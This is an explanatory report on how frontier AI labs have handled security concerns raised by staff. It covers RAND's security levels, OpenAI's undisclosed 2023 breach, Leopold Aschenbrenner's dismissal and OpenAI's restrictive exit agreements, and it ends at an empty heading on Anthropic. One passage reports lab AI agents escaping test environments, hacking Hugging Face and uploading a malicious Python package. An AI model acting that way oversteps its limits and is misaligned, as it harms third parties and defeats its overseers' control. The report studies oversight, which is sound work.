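# How frontier AI labs have treated staff who raised security concerns, and what that means for oversight

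## What lab security protects and why outsiders depend on insiders to learn of its failures

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lab security means protecting what such a company holds (its models, unpublished methods, users' data and computers) against theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. Since 2023, some people who worked at AI companies have warned that this protection was weak. Several say their employer then reprimanded them, dismissed them or bound them to silence, and the companies dispute most of these accounts. People outside the companies have a stake in these disputes because they may depend on insiders to learn that a lab's security is weak.

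On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he adds that no security incident prompted the delay. On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter, who placed both companies "at or just below" level 3 on a five-level scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems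 Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same placing, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3.

Outsiders learned from the chief executive that Anthropic wanted better security than it had, and they learned from two unnamed people roughly how far both labs fell short. Neither statement let them check the security for themselves.

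### What there is to steal, and who might steal it

A lab's most valuable single asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research institute RAND, explains why they deserve the most attention. Training takes vast computing power, data and know-how; the study cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips all of that and needs little more than computers to run the model, free of the lab's monitoring and restrictions. However, a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes the theft easier to notice.

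Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished training methods that would let a rival build a comparable model, lack the bulk of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which current language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

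Labs also hold their users' conversations and uploaded files, and they run very large computer clusters. An intruder who controls those clusters can do harm without stealing anything, for example by altering a model or running one for purposes the lab never approved.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, the last of which handles cybersecurity, warned that six China-based AI firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The firms used distillation, which means capturing a model's outputs and training a different model on them (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Distillation works through the answers a model gives, so a successful campaign is little evidence of how well the lab guards the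 model's weights.

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the greatest threat to algorithmic secrets. It includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and employees who talk too freely at conferences.

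By 2026 labs also faced security threats from their own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that a lab's own AI models had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

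### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and matched a security level to each so that judgments of security could be compared. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 3 also has the protections of levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
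| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but starts with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state |
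| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with the resources of a state |

A lab "just below" level 3 has not quite secured itself against its own staff or organised crime. Level 2 does not account for insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. This shortfall matters as much as the gap between level 3 and the security needed to stop a foreign government, which press accounts focused on in December 2026.

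The scale rests on expert judgement. The experts agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5, and some thought no system could seriously hinder an attacker of the top class. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024 and described its lists of measures as a guide for calibration, with no compliance regime behind them. A single number also hides differences within a lab, which may protect its weights at one level and its methods at a lower one. The table covers only human attackers, so a lab's level does not directly measure how well it contains its own agents.

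Still, people use this scale. The Financial Times's sources used it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to specify what the top level requires of a data centre, takes its terminology from it. But outsiders do not know where labs stand on it. In the talk *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart explained the levels and gave a personal estimate, after saying that the matter was "not publicly stated anywhere".

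RAND also counts reporting problems as part of security. Its level 2 includes telling law enforcement and other relevant parties about actual or suspected severe breaches. Its level 3 includes a programme that lets staff easily raise any security risk with the leadership, which then investigates. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want staff to be able to report security concerns "without fear of reprisal" from level 2 upwards. By that measure, a lab that punishes an honest warning has a security defect.

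The higher levels, though, include measures that would catch an employee who showed a document to a journalist as well as a spy. At level 4, the same study lists surveillance of staff for insider risk, review of what they publish, and "canary traps", which are slightly altered versions of a secret that reveal who leaked it.

### Why the first to know is usually an insider

The theft of a file can go unnoticed for years because the thief copies it and leaves the original in place. RAND notes that most of the advanced intruders known to security experts stayed inside a network for years before anyone discovered them. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lab itself may not know that it has lost something, but an employee can know about a weakness that would make theft possible, and most security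 warnings are about such weaknesses.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that often the only people able to identify a model's risks are those who helped to build it. Governments can also learn of risks from audits and incident reports, but in mid-2025 the United States had mostly not made these mandatory for AI. Even regulators with strong powers rely on insiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012.

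How much outsiders are entitled to know depends on who is responsible for lab security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat it as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Amodei, who works in the industry, has moved partly towards this view. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he used an essay of 30 November to call for independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". In doing so, he more or less conceded that observing from outside is not enough.

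### Where a concern can go

An employee who finds a weakness can report it to a manager or the security team, or bypass them and go to the board. Outside the company, the employee can go to regulators and other officials, independent experts who can judge whether the worry is sound, or the press. El Touny (2026) writes in *Whistleblowing as a Shield* that people usually report internally first, and turn to the government, the media or publication when the company dismisses the complaint or handles it poorly. The dictionary definition of "whistleblower" that El Touny quotes covers only employees who go to a government or law enforcement agency. In the cases below, the word means anyone who reports a danger or wrongdoing from inside an organisation, whether or not the law protects the report.

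A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it says, who makes it and who receives it. For example, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators of both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a security vulnerability that could let someone steal weights or algorithmic secrets, even if the company has broken no law. But Bullock and Arnold point out that it would protect reports about dangers only when they go to appropriate government officials or to someone inside the company. Someone who told a newspaper or a watchdog group the same facts would probably not be protected.

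A private conversation with an outside expert also seems to be unprotected. That is awkward, since a careful person might want a second opinion before accusing an employer. Bullock and Arnold accept the limit because a broader law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor with impunity, a concern that has some merit.

### Four bad responses

A company may hear a concern and ignore it, but this is hard to establish because a considered refusal can look the same as neglect to the employee. RAND's own experts disagreed about which costly measures were worth having, so a manager who turns down a proposal may have made a defensible decision.

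A company may punish an employee who reports a security concern. Retaliation means punishment because of a report, so a dismissal that follows a report does not prove retaliation. The company may have had another reason, including a genuine leak. Advocates sometimes blur this distinction. El Touny writes that all the AI whistleblowers in a list of cases lost their jobs, but the count includes people who resigned in protest.

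A lab may use contracts to keep people silent. Ordinary confidentiality agreements are acceptable, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend them even at level 1. A non-disparagement agreement goes further because the signer promises not to criticise the company, even with public facts. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to accept very broad non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. Such a contract is easy to prove from its text, but its effect is nearly impossible to measure because nobody can count the warnings that people decided not to give.

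Finally, a company may tell neither the public nor the authorities about a breach it knows of. This can happen without any employee having complained, and the silence may be lawful. It may even be sensible for a while, if publishing the details of an unrepaired vulnerability would help the next attacker. The evidence is the date the company found out about the breach and the date it disclosed it, and outsiders often learn the first date only because an insider talked.

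### Security, safety and the strength of the evidence

Security concerns are about someone or something gaining access or control that it should not have, such as through a flaw that would let a foreign state copy a lab's model weights. Safety concerns are about the harm a model may do even when security holds. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example in which nothing is stolen. A lab's internal tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misreports the test results.

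Some of the cases below involve both security and safety. An agent's escape from its test environment is a security failure because the agent uses computers without authorisation, and a safety failure because it does what its makers did not want. Lists of AI whistleblowers also include other kinds of complaint. El Touny's list includes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned about the theft of OpenAI's secrets, alongside people who objected to the use of copyrighted texts or to biased training methods. The complaints about copyright and bias may be serious, but they are poor evidence of how labs treat warnings about security.

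Because the accounts conflict so often, each important claim in these cases needs one of four labels. "Documented" means that a contract, official record, court filing or similar source supports the claim. "Admitted" means that the party it embarrasses has conceded it, as OpenAI did when it apologised for its exit terms and promised not to enforce them. "Alleged" means that the claim rests on one side's word, like the security levels reported in the Financial Times, which come from two unnamed people. "Disputed" means that the other side denies the claim or gives a different account. One event can have more than one label, as when a company admits that it dismissed somebody but disputes the reason.

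## The undisclosed OpenAI breach and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2023 to 2024

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and read a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. OpenAI told its staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told its board, but it did not tell the public or the FBI. The breach became public on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

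In between, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had complained to the board about security. He says the complaint was a major reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. The dates fit poorly with some press reports, which presented the breach as the cause of his complaint.

### What the intruder reached

The Times relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the incident. They said the hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the forum but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. So the hacker obtained some of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, or at least discussion of them, but not its model weights.

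Outsiders cannot tell how valuable the forum discussions were. They might have included the idea behind the next model or only complaints about a slow computer cluster. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that one overheard phone call can give away an important idea. If so, a hacker with access to a forum can learn far more.

OpenAI has since conceded part of this. It did not immediately answer a Reuters request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), but within days a spokesperson emailed a statement to the technology site TechRepublic. In *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, Jackson (2024) quotes the statement, in which OpenAI said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees the year before. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal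 AI details in 2023 breach* includes almost the same sentence. Neither version covers what the hacker took, so that part still depends on the Times's two sources.

### Why OpenAI kept quiet

The same two people said the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They said the executives also saw no danger to national security, because they believed the hacker was acting alone and knew of nothing connecting the hacker to a foreign state.

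The point about customers is fair, since customers whose data is safe don't need to do anything about a breach. But it is irrelevant to anyone worried about where the design details ended up, such as officials who want to keep AI methods from China.

The point about the hacker's identity is weaker. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties, but the Times's report does not explain why, and they chose not to involve the agency best placed to test that belief. A private individual can also sell or publish stolen material. If the executives were right, one person without government backing read the internal discussions of a leading AI lab, which reflects badly on its defences. On RAND's scale, levels 1 and 2 should stop lone hackers.

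A better defence for OpenAI would be that its technology posed little risk to national security, so the hacker took only trade secrets and the company could decide whom to tell. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's copy of the Times report, there was not much evidence that the AI of the day posed a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that even the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm, although it might speed up a bad actor "down the road". The defence is weaker if the hacker stole a method rather than a model, because a method stays useful in later models.

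RAND published its advice to report severe breaches to law enforcement in 2024, after this breach, and people can disagree about whether the hack of a forum counts as severe.

The news made some employees fear that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology, and they questioned how seriously the company took security. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". By July 2024 it had also set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

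### Aschenbrenner's account

According to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), Aschenbrenner enrolled at Columbia University at 15, graduated top of his class at 19 and worked for a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was researching how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

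The main source for what happened to Aschenbrenner at OpenAI is a long interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in early June 2024. Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Goldman presents those words as something he said in the memo, but in the transcript they describe what he thought, and he may have worded the memo more gently. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of people in the leadership, and says most of them called it helpful.

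A few weeks later there was what he calls "a major security incident", which he does not describe. It prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members, and within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he said. Human resources (HR) then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. By his account, the HR person told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admits that he could have been more diplomatic.

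OpenAI promoted Aschenbrenner a few months before it dismissed him, and he recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, praised him warmly in support of the promotion. He does not say whether the promotion came before or after the warning, but if it came after, the warning had not ruined his standing.

In spring 2024 a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a chat that "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The lawyer also asked how secure AGI should be, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. Another question was what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of Aschenbrenner's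 colleagues, went through his digital files and fired him.

The Information broke the news, which Goldman dates to April 2024. A single unnamed source told it that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The reporters could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner says that he and others pressed OpenAI until it explained the leak. He says it was a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI. He had spent a day on it and had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computer cluster. It also contained a link to internal slides, but the link did not work for people outside the company.

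When Aschenbrenner asked which part of his document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was a weak justification, because OpenAI had publicly set a four-year timeline for its superalignment work a couple of months before he wrote the document.

OpenAI also said Aschenbrenner had been unforthcoming because he did not at first remember whom he had sent the document to. It further objected that he had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project.

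Aschenbrenner says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because he already had a warning over the security memo.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's fullest answer came from a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, in the Times in July 2024. She said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that this "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including "his characterizations of our security". Goldman, drawing on news reports, writes that OpenAI also denies that the concerns he took to the board led to his departure, and that it disputes his account of how he came to leave. A month before Bourgeois's statement, the company had not responded when the newsletter Transformer asked for comment for its article *OpenAI employee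 says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

The reply, as the Times printed it, does not mention the HR warning, the remark about racism or the lawyer's questions. The omissions are weak evidence for any conclusion, because employers rarely discuss a former employee's disciplinary record in a newspaper, and a spokesperson who has denied the main charge may see no reason to address the details.

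OpenAI's case on the leak is also stronger than Aschenbrenner suggests. He agrees that he sent a document about the company's security planning to three outsiders. An internal line naming the years the company should plan for is different from a public hope of solving a research problem in four years, and an employer can reasonably treat it as confidential. Aschenbrenner had also been arguing that OpenAI was careless with its secrets, and a lab that took his advice would have to be stricter about sharing documents like this one.

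Aschenbrenner says that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time. If colleagues did the same and kept their jobs, OpenAI enforced its rule selectively, which is a common sign of retaliation. But the evidence for this is thin. He says a few dozen former colleagues were astonished by the dismissal, but they were hearing his version of it, and he is also the source for their reaction.

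### Was his "major security incident" the 2023 breach?

Probably not, if OpenAI's dates are right, but the sources leave it open.

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on the podcast and that he sent his memo to the board after the breach. Fortune (2024) went further and wrote that the breach led him to send the memo. But Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board" the incident before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner said the major incident happened a few weeks after he had written a memo as an employee. If the breach was over before he joined, it cannot have been that incident.

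Aschenbrenner's account of his equity supports OpenAI's dating. He told Patel that he lost his job "right before my cliff", the date on which an employee's first equity vests. Companies commonly set the cliff one year after a person starts. If OpenAI did so, his dismissal in April 2024 means he started in about April 2023 or later, when the breach was already known inside the company.

According to a footnote at the words "major security incident" in Patel's transcript, an item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote includes no replacement link.

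Still, the Times's reporters may have had unpublished reasons for connecting the two. OpenAI also seems to have thought that Aschenbrenner was talking about the breach, since Bourgeois complained about his characterisations of "notably this incident". Aschenbrenner could have the order of events wrong. But if his sequence and OpenAI's dates are both correct, OpenAI had a second incident, serious enough that a worried employee went to the board, and neither side identified it in these exchanges.

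### What both sides accept

| Claim | Label | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a breach in 2023 and told its staff and board | Admitted | OpenAI, in its statements to Jackson and Fox Business |
| The hacker read a forum but did not reach the systems that hold the models | Alleged | Two unnamed people who spoke to the Times |
| Aschenbrenner raised security concerns inside the company | Admitted | Both sides |
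| He sent an internal document to three outside researchers | Admitted | Aschenbrenner |
| That document contained confidential information | Disputed | OpenAI, as he reports its position |
| HR warned him for going to the board | Alleged | Aschenbrenner |
| A lawyer asked about his loyalty | Alleged | Aschenbrenner |
| The warning over the memo turned a second warning into a dismissal | Disputed | Aschenbrenner; OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure |

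### Did the memo cost him his job?

According to the headline of Transformer's article, Aschenbrenner was fired for raising security concerns to the board. He told Patel that OpenAI's main allegation was the leak, but that the memo was "a major reason" because he had already received a warning over it. The memo could have been a major reason even if sharing the document did break the rules.

It could also be nearly consistent with OpenAI's denial. If the leadership warned him for going over its head but did not object to what he wrote, a spokesperson might sincerely say that his security concerns had nothing to do with his dismissal. Patel raised a similar point with him, suggesting that a defender of OpenAI might say he had gone outside the regular chain of command. Patel then answered that the board's job is to see that OpenAI follows its mission, so it needs this sort of information. That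 answer is persuasive, because if staff may raise security concerns only with the executives responsible for security, the board will hear about a weakness only when those executives choose to mention it.

The order of events somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's case. By his account, the lawyer's questions came before OpenAI found the document in his files. If so, the document cannot have started the investigation. But another suspected leak could have, and OpenAI may well have been looking for one, since it dismissed Izmailov on the same ground at about the same time. If Izmailov had given no security warning and lost his job over a similar disclosure, then leaking alone was enough to get a researcher fired. The Information's reporters did not know what either man had leaked, so their article cannot settle the question.

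Company politics may explain the dismissal better than the leak or the memo. Aschenbrenner called his dismissal politically motivated, according to the Times. The Information describes him as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. It also notes that the two dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

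In November 2023 Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Altman's return. He told Patel he thought the board should probably resign, but he disliked the letter because it did not call for an independent board. He also pressed the leadership about OpenAI's public commitments and questioned whether it should build infrastructure with authoritarian governments. If OpenAI dismissed him for disloyalty, it may have treated him badly, but his dismissal would be poor evidence of how it treats warnings about security.

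The HR warning is more useful evidence on that question. Aschenbrenner says HR warned him soon after he wrote to the board, and gave that as the reason. OpenAI had not yet accused him of leaking, so the only other explanation his account allows is perhaps his manner. The warning is also the easiest part of his story to check, because an official warning should have left a record that either side could release. OpenAI might describe the meeting differently, and so far the only evidence for the warning is his word.

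### His credibility and the evidence since 2024

Aschenbrenner had something to gain from telling this story. The interview was tied to the launch of an investment fund, Situational Awareness, and he published a 165-page essay of the same name at the same time. Goldman reports that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. The essay warned governments and investors that AGI was coming soon and that the United States must not fall behind China, and his story of losing his job for worrying about Chinese espionage was good publicity for the essay.

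He also passed on at least one damaging story that he knew only second-hand, unlike his account of the memo and the warning, which concerns things that happened to him. Al-Sibai reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* his claim to have heard "from multiple people" that OpenAI had once planned to start a global bidding war over AGI.

However, Aschenbrenner seems to have lost a good deal by speaking out. He told Patel that OpenAI had offered him close to $1 million in unvested equity, and that he refused to sign the non-disclosure agreement that went with it. The figure is his own, but the offer resembles the exit agreements that other departing employees described that spring. He also conceded that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him and could reasonably have told him that they no longer agreed and should part. These concessions make it less likely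 that he invented his grievance.

Goldman's profile, for which Aschenbrenner declined to comment, adds personal impressions of him and one new accusation. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, admired his readiness to take on a neglected project. A current OpenAI researcher found his willingness to annoy senior people alarming. Multiple researchers also described a holiday party at which he supposedly told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two of Goldman's sources said they overheard the conversation, but Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny that it happened. If it did happen, he was careless with company information on another occasion, but Goldman says it had no connection with the dismissal. On why OpenAI fired him, Goldman repeats the positions that both sides took in 2024.

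Sworn testimony given in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is indirectly relevant to the case. Former board member Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" by Altman that included "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", though he later regretted his part in the attempt to remove Altman.

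This makes it easier to believe that OpenAI's leadership would resent a researcher who took a complaint straight to the board. But it is evidence only about Altman's relations with the board in general, and Aschenbrenner never says that Altman ordered the warning. He also does not say whether he wrote to the board before or after November 2023, when most of its members changed. If he wrote before then, the board members who received his complaint may already have been losing trust in Altman.

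## Exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and the Senate testimony of 2024

After OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, he turned down equity he had not yet earned rather than sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it. Longer-serving employees who left had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they already owned. The press exposed these terms in May 2024. By the end of September, current and former staff had published the Right to Warn letter, at least one whistleblower had complained to a federal regulator, and a former research engineer had told the Senate that OpenAI neglected its security.

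Only the Senate testimony was a warning about security. The exit agreements restricted criticism of any kind, and the letter and the complaint were about employees' freedom to report problems in general. All three are still relevant to security, because someone who has promised not to criticise a company cannot safely criticise its security.

### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI often paid its employees mostly in equity that vested, or became theirs, in stages. Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox on 22 May 2024 that employees tended to think of vested equity as pay they had already received. But because OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell it on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional event at which the company let current and former staff sell.

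OpenAI's power over this equity came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled it, which former employees gave to Piper. Under those documents, anyone who left and did not sign a "general release" within 60 days lost all their vested equity. OpenAI could also, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and it could decide who took part in tender offers.

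A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims. Piper pointed out that even an employee who read the equity documents closely might have expected to sign nothing more than that. The release OpenAI presented was much longer. It included arbitration and non-solicitation terms, a broad promise not to interfere with the company, and promises not to disparage it and to keep the release confidential.

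Piper wrote in her first report, of 17 May (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog), that the ban on criticism applied to people "for the rest of their lives". Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it.

Contracts normally require "consideration", meaning that each side gives the other something of value. In an ordinary severance deal, the company offers extra pay, and a departing employee who refuses to sign forgoes only that pay. OpenAI offered departing employees nothing new for signing. Its consideration was equity they had already earned, so refusing could cost them millions of dollars.

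OpenAI also gave people little time to sign. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the Californian attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

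Most of the former employees gave in. One refused and found a lawyer, and OpenAI warned him in later papers that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Equity that its owner can never sell is worth little, so this threat was nearly as serious as the first. It also allowed OpenAI to say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity back.

### How the secrecy clause hid the agreements

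People under an ordinary non-disparagement agreement can at least say that they signed one, so listeners know not to read anything into their silence. OpenAI's former employees could not say even this. Journalists, officials and current employees therefore had no way to tell whether a former employee was satisfied or had promised to keep quiet, and recruits could not find out from former employees what they would have to sign when they left.

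*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that collected former employees' statements about their terms, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. When it appeared, five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them.

Not everyone who signed felt silenced. One former employee, who contributed to the post and later worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had assumed that OpenAI could not mean to sue people for true and reasonable remarks. This person had never considered that OpenAI might take back the equity or block its sale. Later legal advice was that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

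Others may have been more careful. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even if the lawsuit would fail. Few people can find out within seven days whether a contract is enforceable.

The secrecy clause applied only to people who signed the agreement, so anyone who refused could tell others that it existed.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. He told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and wrote to his team that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. His complaint was about safety, and he did not accuse the company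 of guarding its models badly.

Kokotajlo understood from the exit papers and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he did not sign. He valued it at roughly $1.7 million. In an online discussion, he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, including the equity. If both figures are right, refusing to sign would have reduced the family's wealth from about $2 million to about $300,000.

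He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company was worth more. He did not yet know what he wanted to say, and he admitted to being "a bit scared of media attention". He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. By his account, the company accepted this and they parted ways.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI announced that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so it never had to decide whether to carry out its threat. Kokotajlo had left in April, so if the 60 days ran from his departure, they had not yet ended. But he had made his choice believing he would lose the money, and few employees could afford to do the same.

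OpenAI gave its standard exit papers to everyone who left, whatever they had said before, so this was not retaliation for a warning. The case is better evidence that speaking freely about the company could cost any departing employee money.

Although Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He could say publicly that he distrusted the company, but he could not necessarily describe an unpublished flaw in its systems. Ordinary confidentiality agreements like this one may be the larger obstacle to security warnings, and nobody in 2024 was asking labs to abolish them.

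### What OpenAI admitted and what it withdrew

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He admitted the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision had been in place since 2019 and the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He accepted the blame for the delay.

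The documents Piper then published make it harder to believe that the leadership did not know. Kwon had signed a separation letter stating in plain language that the recipient would lose any vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023.

Altman's signature does not prove he knew about the provision, because executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading every clause. Kwon's letter is more awkward for the company because the demand was plain. When Piper asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress but did not answer directly.

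According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov later stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief by former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The exit terms are documented and admitted, but what Altman knew about them is disputed.

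On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. CNBC saw the memo, and NBC Los Angeles (2024) carried its report. A spokesperson added that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

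A mutual provision also bars the company from criticising the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees were released, so some remained under their old terms. Those still bound may include people who knew a lot, since senior employees are more likely to have had the bargaining power to get a mutual provision.

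OpenAI did not make an equally firm promise about tender offers. Its spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". Piper thought the company should commit to not excluding anyone from a sale for refusing to sign an exit agreement or for criticising OpenAI.

OpenAI's retreat was large and came within a week of the first report, but it was voluntary. Bullock and Arnold note that it did not change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms, so another lab could still propose equally broad ones.

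### What Anthropic acknowledged

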